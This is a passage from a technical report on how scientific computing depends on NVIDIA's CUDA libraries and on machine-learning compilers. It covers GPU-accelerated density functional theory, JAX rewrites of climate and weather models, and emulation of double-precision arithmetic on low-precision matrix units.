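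Some of the work on cuDSS aims to improve its accuracy. Dividing by a very small number during elimination magnifies rounding errors, so solvers rearrange the equations to avoid it. NVIDIA reports that version 1.0 rearranges them better, which cut errors on some public test matrices by as much as ten orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's documentation for the preview version also lists a format that joins two double-precision numbers to store about twice as many digits, whereas AI developers have been moving towards fewer digits.

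### One calculation, from physics to library calls

Plane-wave density functional theory uses most of these operations in a single program. It is a standard way to compute the properties of a crystal from quantum mechanics. The electrons in a solid all influence one another, and nobody can compute their joint behaviour exactly for more than a few atoms. The theory replaces it with separate wave functions in a shared potential, which depends on how densely the electrons fill each point in space. Each wave function ψ satisfies

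H ψ = λ S ψ

where H describes the energy of an electron, λ is the energy of that particular state, and S corrects for a simplification near the atomic nuclei.

*GPU acceleration of plane-wave density functional theory calculations in ABINIT* (Lygatsika, Sarraute and colleagues, 2026) describes moving ABINIT, an open-source program for these calculations, onto GPUs. ABINIT writes each wave function as a sum of plane waves, regular waves that fill the crystal. With N plane waves and M wave functions, the coefficients form a table Ψ with N rows and M columns. One test, on the boundary between solid and liquid titanium, used 255 atoms, 34,576 plane waves and 8,192 wave functions, so the table held 283 million complex numbers and took up 4.5 gigabytes.

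On an NVIDIA GPU, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The program copies Ψ to the GPU and keeps it there for the rest of the round.
2. It applies H to every column of Ψ. For the kinetic energy, it multiplies each coefficient by a number. For most of the potential, cuFFT converts the wave functions from plane waves to points in space, the program multiplies them by the potential at each point, and cuFFT converts them back. The part of the potential that depends on the atoms' inner structure becomes matrix products in cuBLAS.
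3. It applies H several times in a combination that strengthens the lowest-energy states and suppresses the rest.
4. cuBLAS multiplies Ψ by HΨ and SΨ to make two much smaller matrices, with M rows and columns. cuSOLVER solves the eigenvalue problem for them, and cuBLAS uses the solution to improve Ψ.
5. The program computes the new electron density and potential and starts another round, until the density stops changing.

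The program never stores H itself. With a million plane waves, H would have a trillion entries and fill 16 terabytes.

A single wave function is too little work for a GPU, so the team uses *batching*, handing the library many small tasks in one call. cuFFT transforms a group of wave functions at once. cuBLAS has a similar routine for groups of small matrix products, and the team reordered ABINIT's loops to use it. AI developers do the same when they process many examples together.

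In the titanium test, two nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) with GPUs finished sooner than eight without. With GPUs, the repeated applications of H took very little time, and step 4 took most of the run time. The eigenvalue routine in that step ran no faster on eight GPU nodes than on one. A better GEMM would speed up parts of ABINIT, but its users would gain more from a better eigenvalue routine, which AI companies have little reason to write.

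Small crystals have needed a different kind of batching. Programs must solve the equations separately for a set of sample points, or *k-points*, that represent the different ways a wave can repeat through the crystal. A small repeating unit can need hundreds or thousands of them. VASP, the most widely used program of this type, used to process them one at a time on a GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Tackling GPU Bottlenecks in Plane-Wave DFT with K-Point Batching and Mixed Precision* (2026), a calculation for one iron atom with 752 k-points ran eight times slower on a GPU than on an ordinary processor.

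NVIDIA's new library for VASP, Daviator, processes the k-points together. NVIDIA projects that a large set of such calculations would finish up to 22 times as fast as on ordinary processors and cost up to 75% less. These figures are NVIDIA's best cases, and the old version was weakest on small crystals. Another option runs selected steps in single precision, which roughly doubles the speed on workstation cards with slow double precision. VASP's developers have advised against gaming cards, partly because these cards do double-precision arithmetic slowly.

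NVIDIA presents Daviator as a tool for making AI training data. A *machine-learned force field* is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, using far less computation than density functional theory. Training a new one takes tens to hundreds of millions of calculations like those above. Daviator therefore reduces the computation needed to develop one kind of AI, although it contains only physics. MIRI's November agreement would probably not restrict it, because a force field is a specific application and doesn't advance general AI abilities. A rule that covered any software used to produce training data would also restrict quantum chemistry.

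### Which routines AI also needs

Training a large language model consists mostly of dense matrix products and attention. It reduces the model's errors through many small adjustments to the weights, which don't require solving large systems of equations. The table sorts the routines by whether training needs them.

| Routine | Library | Typical scientific use | Use in training large AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
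| Matrix multiplication in 8 or 16 bits | cuBLAS | Emulation, some mixed-precision methods | Most of the arithmetic |
| Matrix multiplication in double precision | cuBLAS | Chemistry, materials, inside sparse solvers | Hardly any |
| Eigenvalues and dense equations | cuSOLVER | Chemistry, vibrations | A few training methods |
| Fourier transforms | cuFFT | Materials, waves, signals | Rare |
| Sparse matrix times vector | cuSPARSE | Iterative solvers in engineering | Rare |
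| Direct solution of sparse equations | cuDSS | Structures, circuits, power grids | Hardly any |

There are exceptions. Shampoo, a method for adjusting a network's weights, can use an eigenvalue routine, and some image networks use Fourier transforms. Li and Liu also mention machine learning among the fields that need to solve large systems of equations, but they mean statistical methods that use tables of similarities between data points, not language models.

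A government could exempt cuFFT, cuSPARSE and cuDSS from a restriction and give up almost no control over frontier AI. A rule for cuBLAS would be harder to draft, because the library contains both the 8-bit routines that AI developers use and the double-precision ones that chemists use. The same team may work on both, and a better way of moving tiles through memory can help in either format.

Some of NVIDIA's more basic software also serves both science and AI. CCCL, a collection of building blocks for parallel programs, gained two features in November 2026, according to *NVIDIA CUDA 13.5 Brings NVIDIA Vera Rubin GA Support* (NVIDIA, 2026). One computes a running total that is exactly the same every time, which is useful for checking a simulation. The other picks the largest values from many lists at once and is already part of FlashInfer, a library for running language models.

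### The closed parts of CUDA

cuDSS is closed-source and NVIDIA doesn't document its exact algorithm, so the developers of the block-tridiagonal solver could only guess how it orders its elimination, using jumps in its running time as clues. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes most of CUDA as closed, including the compiler, the driver library and the mathematics libraries. NVIDIA also doesn't document its GPUs' machine code, the instructions the chip carries out.

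NVIDIA publishes the source of other parts, including its Linux kernel module (the driver software that connects the operating system to the GPU) and CCCL. Even closed libraries can allow some outside work. One team, for example, replaced the ordering step in cuDSS.

NVIDIA does not document its GPUs' machine code, so most programmers rely on the company's software to use new hardware features. It does document PTX, an intermediate language one level above machine code. Open compilers such as Triton's produce PTX, which NVIDIA's closed software then translates for each chip. When NVIDIA adds a matrix instruction to a new GPU, Triton's users can't benefit until the company updates that translator. Its own engineers, however, can prepare cuBLAS before the chip goes on sale. CUDA 13.5 brought full support for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's latest generation.

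This arrangement suits many scientists. A program that calls cuBLAS can run faster on a new chip without any change to its code, and NVIDIA does some of the scientific programming itself. *Strategies to Accelerate VASP with GPUs Using OpenACC*, by Maintz and Wetzstein, who both worked at NVIDIA, describes moving VASP's main solvers to GPUs. But scientists depend on NVIDIA to keep doing this work, and the company earns far more from AI than from science.

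### What the licence allows

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA 13.3, was last revised in January 2026. It lets developers use the toolkit for free and distribute compiled copies of cuBLAS, cuFFT, cuSPARSE and cuSOLVER inside their own applications. They may develop those applications only for systems with NVIDIA GPUs, and they may not reverse-engineer the toolkit.

Clause 1.2(8) bars users from reverse-engineering the toolkit's output "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* traces the wording to the licence text installed with CUDA 11.6. The article suggests that NVIDIA was targeting Chinese GPU makers and ZLUDA, a project that runs compiled CUDA programs on non-NVIDIA chips.

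Clause 1.2(8) is narrower than that headline suggests. It covers what the toolkit produces, such as a compiled program, and doesn't mention the source code that a scientist writes. It doesn't appear to stop a laboratory that still has its source code from rewriting it for AMD's chips and compiling it with AMD's tools. The clause matters more to a laboratory that bought a compiled program, because it would have to wait for the seller to produce another version.

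NVIDIA also reserves the right to change the toolkit without notice, and to end the licence if it stops providing the toolkit in a country or decides that providing it is no longer commercially viable. Users would then have to stop using the toolkit and destroy their copies, but applications they had already distributed would be unaffected. Users must also obey American export law. A government that wanted to limit this software, or at least future versions of it, could put pressure on NVIDIA instead of finding every user.

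### AMD, Intel and portable code

AMD and Intel offer their own platforms, ROCm and oneAPI. TechPowerUp (2024) describes them as open alternatives to CUDA, though neither is fully open. AMD publishes the source code of ROCm's main mathematics libraries, which have names similar to NVIDIA's (rocBLAS, rocFFT, rocSOLVER), but its GPUs also run closed firmware, the software built into the device. Intel publishes its compiler and the oneAPI specification but distributes MKL in compiled form.

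ABINIT is a good test of how far these alternatives work. Its first GPU version, from 2012, used custom CUDA kernels and ran only on NVIDIA's chips. Lygatsika and colleagues describe a complete rewrite over the past two years that avoids custom kernels. They wrote a thin layer over the vendors' libraries, so that the same line of ABINIT calls cuFFT on an NVIDIA chip and rocFFT on an AMD one. They mark the loops that should run on a GPU with OpenMP, a standard that compilers from several vendors support.

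The program now runs on both companies' chips, but it gained more speed on NVIDIA's, mainly because the eigenvalue routine was far slower in AMD's rocSOLVER than in NVIDIA's cuSOLVER, even after AMD had improved it. Anyone may read and fix AMD's version, but that hasn't been enough to make it competitive, because a good eigenvalue routine takes years of funded specialist work.

Other teams use *portability layers*, libraries that let a programmer write a loop once and compile it for several makes of GPU. Kokkos, RAJA and SYCL are the best known. *ShyLU node* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a set of sparse solvers that use Kokkos, and lists both open and vendor-made alternatives. Li and Liu discuss SuperLU_DIST and MUMPS, two long-established open direct solvers for the largest systems of equations.

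These layers make it easier to change vendors, but they don't replace the vendor's software. Kokkos code still goes through CUDA on an NVIDIA GPU and ROCm on an AMD GPU. A team also has to learn the layer and depend on its developers. Li and Liu complain that the vendors still share no standard for programming GPUs.

### Could a scientific centre do without the vendor?

A centre that is buying a new machine can do without NVIDIA. Li and Liu note that GPUs supply over 90% of the computing power of the three American exascale machines, which can each perform at least a billion billion double-precision operations per second. Frontier and El Capitan use AMD GPUs, and Aurora uses Intel GPUs. The national laboratories that run these machines had the money and staff to rewrite their programs. A university department with one programmer and a commercial package might not be able to switch.

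Doing without GPUs altogether would be a bigger loss. Eight ordinary nodes were slower than two GPU nodes on the titanium calculation, so a centre would need more than four times as many nodes to match the GPUs' speed. Some work would suffer much less. An ordinary processor may solve a single sparse system well, as it did in the chip-heating tests.

The remaining option is to keep NVIDIA's chips and replace its software, which looked nearly hopeless until this year. In October 2026 Stapleton released CUDA++, which replaces the parts of CUDA that run alongside an application. One engineer built it by directing AI coding agents. It works on the GB10, the chip in a small desktop computer that NVIDIA sells to developers, and needs none of NVIDIA's compilers or mathematics libraries when it runs.

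Stapleton first wrote a program of about 900 lines that communicates with NVIDIA's open kernel module the same way the closed driver library does. Next, to work out the undocumented machine code, the agents compiled small test kernels with NVIDIA's compiler and studied the output, consulted an open compiler from the graphics project Mesa, and ran candidate instructions on the chip until their predictions matched the results bit for bit. The first kernel ran on 26 September. By 21 October the software was running a language model with 35 billion parameters, and its output matched an exact reference calculation.

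Stapleton's method doesn't seem to break clause 1.2(8), because the software still targets an NVIDIA chip. The method still needs NVIDIA's kernel module, though a replacement is in progress. It also needs NVIDIA's firmware, which the chip accepts only with the company's digital signature. Even with reverse engineering, a centre could not substitute its own firmware without that signature or a flaw in the check.

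For a scientific centre, the harder problem is probably the amount of software it would need. Stapleton tested sums, memory operations and nine mathematical functions such as logarithms, and ran a language model. A materials group would also need fast double-precision Fourier transforms and an eigenvalue routine, and an engineering group would need a sparse solver that stays accurate on difficult matrices. They would need all of this for data-centre chips too, and again for each new generation. AI agents make that work much cheaper, but AMD's trouble with a single eigenvalue routine suggests that much work remains after a program is correct.

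Most centres could therefore leave NVIDIA, given a few years and a budget for rewriting code, but usually only by moving to another vendor. If a restriction stopped NVIDIA from improving its libraries, existing programs would keep working on existing machines, and outside researchers could still speed up particular steps. Centres would be in trouble when they bought the next generation of chips, because someone would have to write the software needed to make those chips useful.

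## Whether compilers built for machine learning serve scientific computing

Scientists depend on compilers where the vendors' libraries fall short. Triton and XLA were developed for neural networks, but in the autumn of 2026 several teams published tests of them on calculations involving seismic waves, soil, weather and rain. The compilers did well on large, regular arrays whose elements all undergo the same operations. They did worse when data were scattered in memory, array sizes changed during a calculation, or the chip lacked the necessary precision.

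### How Triton and XLA produce code

Triton compiles a kernel in stages when a program first calls it. *Xe-Forge* (Spoczynski, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages. In a kernel that adds two long lists, for example, each running copy might handle 1,024 numbers.

1. *From Python to tiles.* Triton reads the Python function and translates it into Triton-IR. An *intermediate representation*, or IR, is a form of a program between source code and machine code. At this stage the kernel is still a few operations on whole tiles: load 1,024 numbers, load another 1,024, add them, store the result.
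2. *From tiles to threads.* The compiler converts this into Triton-GPU-IR, which records which threads hold which parts of each tile. With four warps there are 128 threads, so each thread gets eight numbers.
3. *Rearrangement.* The compiler arranges the loads so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, which the chip can fetch together. If the kernel has a loop, the compiler can also overlap the loading of the next tile with arithmetic on the current one.
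4. *Machine code.* The compiler converts the result into a general low-level language, LLVM IR, and then into code for the target: PTX for NVIDIA's GPUs, AMDGCN for AMD's or SPIR-V for Intel's. Intel's own software finishes the translation from SPIR-V, as NVIDIA's does from PTX.

XLA might, for example, compile a weather program written in JAX that computes wind speed as √(u² + v²), where the arrays u and v hold the eastward and northward wind at every grid point.

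1. *Tracing.* JAX runs the Python function once with placeholders that have a shape and a number format but no values. It records each operation in a graph, in this case two squares, a sum and a square root.
2. *A standard form.* JAX writes the graph in StableHLO, a format that PyTorch programs can use too. According to *SCALE-Sim TPU* (2026), a paper on modelling the speed of Google's chips, each entry gives the type of operation, the shapes of the arrays and the number format. Nothing in the operations themselves shows whether the numbers stand for wind or for words.
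3. *Fusion.* XLA merges operations into fewer kernels. Four separate kernels would read or write a whole array nine times. One fused kernel reads u and v, does all the arithmetic in registers and writes the speed, which takes three passes. Memory bandwidth limits arithmetic this simple, so the fused version should run about three times as fast.
4. *Code for the chip.* XLA generates machine code for the target chip. On NVIDIA's GPUs, it can hand large matrix products to cuBLAS.

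Both compilers rely on LLVM and MLIR, two open-source projects with many users outside AI. LLVM, which dates from the early 2000s, is a set of compiler components built around the low-level language in Triton's fourth step. Compilers for C, Rust, Swift and Julia translate programs into that language, and LLVM turns it into machine code for most common processors and for NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs. Miniskar, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *JLIR* that a program loses much of its structure in this first translation. A loop over a grid may reach LLVM as bare address arithmetic, which makes it hard for a compiler to work out that it could split the loop into tiles or run its steps in parallel.

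MLIR keeps that structure for longer. In *MLIR*, Lattner, Amini and colleagues (2020) trace its origin to machine-learning frameworks at Google, which had accumulated many separate compilers with no common foundation. Compilers for Fortran, Swift, Rust and Julia had a similar problem, because the developers of each had to maintain their own high-level representation, so the team built one general toolkit. A developer defines a *dialect*, a vocabulary of operations for one kind of program, and then converts programs from it in small steps into simpler dialects and finally into LLVM's language. MLIR is now part of the LLVM project. Triton-IR and StableHLO are MLIR dialects, but LLVM's Fortran compiler, Flang, also uses MLIR, so a rule against improving it would affect people who compile Fortran too.

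### A seismic stencil in Triton

Oil and gas companies map underground rock by simulating how sound waves travel through it. *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (Ewart and Araya-Polo, 2026) tests whether compilers designed for neural networks suit this work. Ewart is at Intel, and Araya-Polo is at TotalEnergies, which developed the program they started from.

The stencil updated each grid point from its own value and those of 24 neighbours, four on each side in each of three directions. The grid had 800 points on each side, or 512 million in total, and used 32-bit numbers. An outer shell 27 points thick absorbed the waves so that they didn't bounce back from the edge.

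A group of threads moves a tile, typically 16 by 16 points, through the grid one layer at a time. It holds nine consecutive layers and at each step drops the oldest and loads a new one, so the neighbours ahead and behind need hardly any extra reads from memory. Most of the neighbours in the other two directions come from the chip's caches.

Ewart and Araya-Polo wrote this kernel in Triton and in TinyTC, Intel's tile compiler for its own GPUs. TinyTC's users write the intermediate representation by hand, much as NVIDIA's users can with CUDA Tile. For comparison, Ewart and Araya-Polo also wrote a SYCL version that explicitly used shared memory and an OpenMP version that only marked the loops to run on the GPU.

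On Intel's B580, a gaming card, TinyTC updated 15.6 billion grid points per second, Triton 13.5 billion, SYCL 12.2 billion and OpenMP 7.8 billion. All these runs started from random data, which is a fairer test than the usual grid of zeros because the B580 compresses data on its way from memory, and zeros compress very well. Starting from zeros, TinyTC reached 35.8 billion points per second over the first 1,000 steps. The advantage shrank as waves filled the grid, and the average over 4,000 steps was 23.8 billion.

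Memory bandwidth limits the speed of every version. The B580 can do about 13,700 billion operations and read about 405 billion bytes per second, so a kernel needs roughly 34 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. TinyTC's main kernel did 1.9 operations per byte, using 95% of the bandwidth and 5% of the peak arithmetic rate. Triton's kernel used the bandwidth just as fully but did only 1.35 operations per byte, because it fetched more data from main memory for the same work.

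Triton's extra traffic arises because the Triton code doesn't use an instruction on Intel's GPUs that fetches a whole rectangle of data at once. Triton can generate this instruction, but only if the programmer describes the data with a *tensor descriptor*, and Ewart and Araya-Polo did not have time to add one. They expect that adding it would close the gap, so TinyTC's lead may be mostly due to this omission.

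The same Triton code ran on seven chips from three companies. The table gives speeds over 4,000 steps. The runs on Intel's chips started from random data.

| Chip | Measured bandwidth, billion bytes per second | Triton, billion points per second | TinyTC, billion points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel B580 | 400 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| Intel B70 | 540 | 16.6 | 20.2 |
| Intel Max 1550 (half the chip) | 1,000 | 33.1 | 34.1 |
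| NVIDIA A100 | 1,806 | 35.2 | – |
| NVIDIA RTX 6000 | 1,484 | 41.6 | – |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,917 | 42.9 | – |
| AMD MI325X | 4,526 | 60.6 | – |

On Intel's chips, the kernel's speed rose roughly in line with bandwidth, but the other chips were slower than their bandwidth would predict. AMD's MI325X has 11 times the bandwidth of Intel's B580 but ran the kernel only 4.5 times as fast. Ewart and Araya-Polo suspect that their kernel depends on large caches close to the arithmetic circuits, which Intel's design provides, and that the other chips need code that manages shared memory explicitly. They haven't tested this. The same portable kernel ran on every chip tested, but it left a good deal of speed unused on the most expensive ones.

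### A land model and a weather model in JAX

The Community Land Model (CLM) simulates soil, snow, vegetation and crops as part of a larger climate model. It is written in Fortran and runs mainly on ordinary processors. Yuan, Wei and colleagues rewrote it in JAX (*CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, 2026). The rewritten model contains no neural network, but XLA compiles most of it, and Triton compiles some GPU kernels that the team wrote in Pallas, JAX's kernel language.

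CLM-JAX took 0.77 seconds to simulate an hour on one NVIDIA A800 GPU. The original Fortran version took 3.11 seconds on 64 processor cores when built with the GNU compiler and 1.98 seconds with Intel's, so the GPU version was 4.04 and 2.57 times as fast. Both programs ran in double precision. Simulating five years took CLM-JAX a little over nine hours, compared with 24 for the Intel build.

Part of that lead comes from how poorly the original uses many cores. With Intel's compiler, 64 cores ran it only about 20 times as fast as one. If its speed had risen in proportion to the number of cores, 51 cores would have matched the GPU. The timings also exclude JAX's compilation time, which probably matters little in a nine-hour run but could matter in a short one.

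Checking that the new program was correct was harder, because rounding differences grow during a long simulation and even two correct programs won't match digit for digit. To measure how much such small differences change CLM's results, Yuan and colleagues ran the original ten times, each time changing the initial soil temperature by about 10⁻¹⁴ of a degree, which is close to the limit of double precision. They compared all 45 pairs of runs and took the median difference for each variable at each time. Over five simulated years, CLM-JAX generally differed from the original by less than this median for all 32 variables they examined.

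The test was sensitive enough that, during development, any error in the new code pushed the differences well above the median. Some errors affected quantities that the model updates once a year, so they appeared only after a full year. The test covered one standard configuration, with the weather supplied from outside the model.

Much the same team has rewritten WRF, a widely used regional weather model. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WRF-JAX v1.1.28*, report that the new version on one A800 GPU ran 1.17 times as fast as the GNU-compiled original on 128 processes, and 1.05 times as fast as the Intel-compiled original on 128 processes. They ported a single set of physics options, which uses about 16% of WRF's half a million lines of executable code. That speed is useful, but would hardly justify the rewrite by itself.

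Automatic differentiation is the stronger reason for the rewrite. Training a neural network requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and JAX calculates this automatically. CLM-JAX uses the same feature to calculate how later soil temperatures depend on 1.9 million initial ones, in a single backward pass through 100 time steps. Forecasters can use such gradients to adjust a model's starting state until it fits observations. WRF's older tool for this supports only some simplified physics.

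The gradients from CLM-JAX were mostly accurate. The team checked them by rerunning the model with slightly different temperatures. Where the reruns gave a stable estimate, about 96% of the gradients passed, which for most meant agreeing with the estimate to within 1%. The reruns gave no stable estimate in 28% of cases, mainly because the ground was frozen or snow-covered. A thawing layer stays at the freezing point while its ice melts, so its temperature briefly stops responding to changes.

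### JAX compared with OpenACC

OpenACC lets programmers run existing Fortran code on a GPU by adding directives, special comments that mark which loops to run there. Linck, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX*, compared OpenACC with JAX at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States. They tested both on the Kessler scheme, a simple model of how cloud water turns into rain. The scheme divides the air into columns, each with 56 levels in this test, and can process every column independently.

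Four language models each translated the scheme into JAX, as part of an automated process that tested and repaired their code. The table gives running times in milliseconds for one call in double precision. Both GPU versions ran on an NVIDIA A100. The JAX version in the table is the fastest of the four translations and was written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Columns | Fortran on one core | OpenACC | JAX |
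|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 496 | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| 100,000 | 4,986 | 54.4 | 16.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 54,547 | 751 | 153 |

OpenACC was faster on small problems, where JAX's fixed overhead per call takes up most of its run time. The two were equally fast at 10,000 columns. JAX was more than three times as fast as OpenACC at 100,000 columns and almost five times as fast at a million.

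However, JAX's advantage depended on how the translator had written the code. The versions from Claude and GPT gave equally accurate results but took 63 and 61 milliseconds at 100,000 columns, slower than OpenACC. Both versions selected particular levels by index, updated them and wrote them back. Gemini's version applied each formula to the whole array and used a mask to discard the results that didn't apply. In a test with 1,000 columns, XLA needed 138 operations to run Gemini's code and 292 for each of the others.

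The fourth translation, from Qwen, processed the columns one at a time. It needed 190,546 operations for the same 1,000 columns, and at 10,000 columns it took about 13 times as long as Fortran on a single core. Five attempts to repair the loop during translation all failed.

All these timings exclude compilation and the movement of data between CPU and GPU. Linck and colleagues estimate that moving and rearranging the data for a million columns took about 1,037 milliseconds, nearly seven times as long as the calculation. If a weather model ran only its rain scheme on the GPU, the speedup over Fortran on one CPU core would fall from 357-fold to about 46-fold. A program such as CLM-JAX avoids most of these transfers by keeping its whole state on the GPU.

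### Where these compilers fit badly

Both compilers have trouble with irregular data. CLM treats lakes, crops, cities and glaciers differently, and the Fortran version keeps lists of the places where each process applies. JAX requires the shape of every array before it compiles, so CLM-JAX uses masks and index arrays of fixed size. A mask wastes arithmetic on places where the process doesn't apply, so some parts of CLM-JAX copy the data for the relevant places into a compact array and then copy the results back.

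Scattered data slow a Triton program more on some chips than on others. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler for a chip that Meta designed to run its AI models. The chip's fast copying circuits can fetch data only in regular patterns, with fixed steps between addresses. If the compiler can't find such a pattern, small general-purpose cores fetch the numbers one at a time, which is much slower. GPUs handle scattered reads better. Solving an engineer's sparse matrix equations requires many such reads, so a chip like Meta's would probably be poorly suited to the job.

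Fortran programs also routinely overwrite their arrays. JAX arrays can't be changed after they're created, so every process in CLM-JAX takes the old state as input and returns a new one. The programmers had to turn each dependence that was implicit in the Fortran code's shared variables into an explicit input or output. JAX has indexed updates that look like overwriting, but they can prevent fusion, and Linck and colleagues treat them as a serious performance fault.

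Compilation takes time, and a program whose arrays change shape has to compile repeatedly. Hauck, Kabel and Gauger (2025) had this problem in *Performance Benchmarking of Tensor Trains for Quantum-Inspired Homogenization*. They wanted to predict the stiffness of a composite material from a detailed scan of its structure. A *tensor train* compresses such a scan into a chain of small tables, whose sizes, called ranks, change during the calculation. Each new size triggers another compilation, so the team reduced the number of different sizes by allowing only multiples of 16, which wastes some memory and arithmetic.

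The same benchmark included a Google TPU, where the main difficulty was precision. Google designed TPUs around BF16, which keeps far too few digits for this work. The highest precision Hauck and colleagues could set was complex64, which stores a complex number as two 32-bit values. Even at that precision, the standard method for compressing the tables, singular value decomposition, failed to converge on the TPU above about 128 points, so they replaced it there with a slower method that tolerates rounding errors better. CLM-JAX does all its calculations in double precision, so moving it to a TPU would take more than recompiling it.

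The TPU beat an A100 at some of the basic steps, including the replacement method. But in the full calculation on the simpler of two test materials, the A100 handled about 70 billion grid points and the TPU about a million, partly because the TPU had less memory. The TPU was also more than ten times slower. A conventional program built on cuFFT ran out of memory beyond about 17 million points but was faster than the new method at the sizes it could handle. Hauck and colleagues expect their method to overtake it on larger grids, though that is an extrapolation.

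### How much science depends on new compiler research

Most of these projects used the compilers without modifying them. CLM-JAX and WRF-JAX run on numbered releases of JAX. All four versions of the rain scheme went through the same compiler, so the largest differences in their speed came from the translated code. Even Triton's deficit on the seismic stencil might disappear with a feature Triton already has.

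Newer compiler features still help. JAX can save compiled code and reuse it in later runs. Hauck and colleagues described this feature as experimental and expected it to relieve their compilation problem. WRF-JAX now uses such a cache to start faster. The feature also helps anyone who repeatedly starts the same AI model.

Research aimed entirely at AI can also produce tools that scientists could use. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel built a system in which a language model rewrites existing Triton kernels for Intel's GPUs and tests each change on the chip. On 97 neural-network kernels, they report an average speed 1.17 times that of ordinary PyTorch. One stage updates how a kernel describes blocks of memory, which is closely related to the change the seismic kernel still needs. Nobody seems to have tried the system on a stencil.

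As with the vendors' libraries, the dependence is strongest when a new chip comes out, because someone has to write a *back end*, the part of a compiler that produces code for that chip. Meta's team reused Triton's parser and MLIR's tools and wrote the rest of its compiler from scratch. Science would lose little without that back end, since Meta's chip only runs finished AI models. But without a back end for the next general-purpose GPU, the seismic code and CLM-JAX would miss that GPU's new features or might not run on it at all.

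Scientists have alternatives to the AI compilers. *Oceananigans.jl* (2023) describes an ocean model written from scratch for GPUs in Julia, a language for numerical work. The model uses Julia's own portable kernel tools and can simulate the world's oceans at quarter-degree resolution on one NVIDIA V100, a GPU from 2017. But it still depends on LLVM, which both Julia and Triton use to compile code.

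Scientific laboratories also do their own compiler research. Miniskar and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, found MLIR hard for scientists to extend because it requires C++ and fixed data types. They built a similar system inside Julia that finds parallel loops in ordinary code and turns them into GPU kernels. On an A100, it reached 96% of the speed of handwritten code for pricing financial options and 87% for a simple double-precision matrix product. They also tested it on a grid stencil and on kernels from Llama 3, Meta's language model. One Llama kernel, a matrix–vector product, ran 85 times as fast as serial Julia.

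## How double-precision results are computed on matrix units built for AI

NVIDIA's B300, a data-centre chip from 2025, can do 1.2 trillion double-precision operations per second, about a thirtieth of what the B200 before it could do. Yet a chemist can get double-precision matrix products out of a B300 much faster than that figure suggests, because software can combine many low-precision products into one accurate result. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, list these peak rates, in trillions of operations per second:

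| Chip | FP64 | INT8 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 37 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 150 | 4,500 | 14,000 |
| Rubin | 33 | 250 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The two main methods of emulation are named after Katsuhisa Ozaki, a numerical analyst at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan.

### Scheme I: slices

Suppose a calculator can only multiply two-digit numbers, and you need 1,234 × 5,678. You can write the numbers as 12 × 100 + 34 and 56 × 100 + 78, and do four small multiplications: 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. Shifting these into place and adding them gives exactly 7,006,652. If you leave out 34 × 78, you get 7,004,000, which is off by less than 0.04%.

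Ozaki scheme I does the same with whole matrices and binary digits:

1. The program scales each row of A and each column of B by a power of two, so that all the numbers in a row or column share one exponent.
2. It cuts the scaled numbers into slices of 7 or 8 bits. A becomes a sum of low-precision matrices A₁ + A₂ + …, and B becomes B₁ + B₂ + ….
3. The matrix units multiply the slices in pairs. With INT8 slices this step has no rounding error, because the 32-bit running total has room for about 131,000 products of two 8-bit numbers.
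4. The program scales each result back and adds them all up in double precision.

Splitting each matrix into k slices gives k² pairs of slices to multiply. The program skips the pairs whose products are too small to matter, which leaves k(k + 1)/2. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, which take 7 or 8 INT8 slices, so one matrix product becomes 28 or 36 INT8 products.

The number of slices needed, seven or eight, depends on how the program stores signs. A plain INT8 slice uses one of its bits for a sign, although the whole number needs only one. Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, recover those bits by carrying. In 123 × 256 + 200, for example, the 200 is too big for a signed 8-bit slice, so they store the number as 124 × 256 − 56. Using seven slices instead of eight reduces the number of products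 from 36 to 28.

A B200 does about 120 INT8 operations in the time it takes to do one double-precision operation. Scheme I with 28 products could therefore be at most 4.3 times as fast as the chip's own double-precision arithmetic.

Slicing also works for other formats. FP32 has 24 significant bits, three times as many as BF16. *Error Analysis of Matrix Multiplication Emulation Using Ozaki-II Scheme* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) describes an earlier algorithm, BF16x9, that splits each FP32 matrix into three BF16 matrices.

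### Scheme II: remainders

Doubling the number of slices roughly quadruples the number of matrix products to compute. *Ozaki Scheme II* (Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, 2025) avoids this growth by using remainders instead of slices.

The product of the row (123, −45) and the column (67, 89) is 123 × 67 − 45 × 89 = 4,236. A program can compute this using only small numbers. It first chooses three divisors, or *moduli*, no two of which share a factor, such as 19, 21 and 23. It then replaces every number with its remainder for each modulus. The remainder of −45 for the modulus 19 is 12, because −45 = −3 × 19 + 12.

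| Modulus | Remainders of 123 and −45 | Remainders of 67 and 89 | Row times column | Remainder of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9, 12 | 10, 13 | 90 + 156 = 246 | 18 |
| 21 | 18, 18 | 4, 5 | 72 + 90 = 162 | 15 |
| 23 | 8, 1 | 21, 20 | 168 + 20 = 188 | 4 |

Adding and multiplying remainders gives the same remainder as adding and multiplying the original numbers, so 4,236 must also leave remainders of 18, 15 and 4 when divided by 19, 21 and 23. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, only one number in any run of 19 × 21 × 23 = 9,177 consecutive integers leaves those three remainders.

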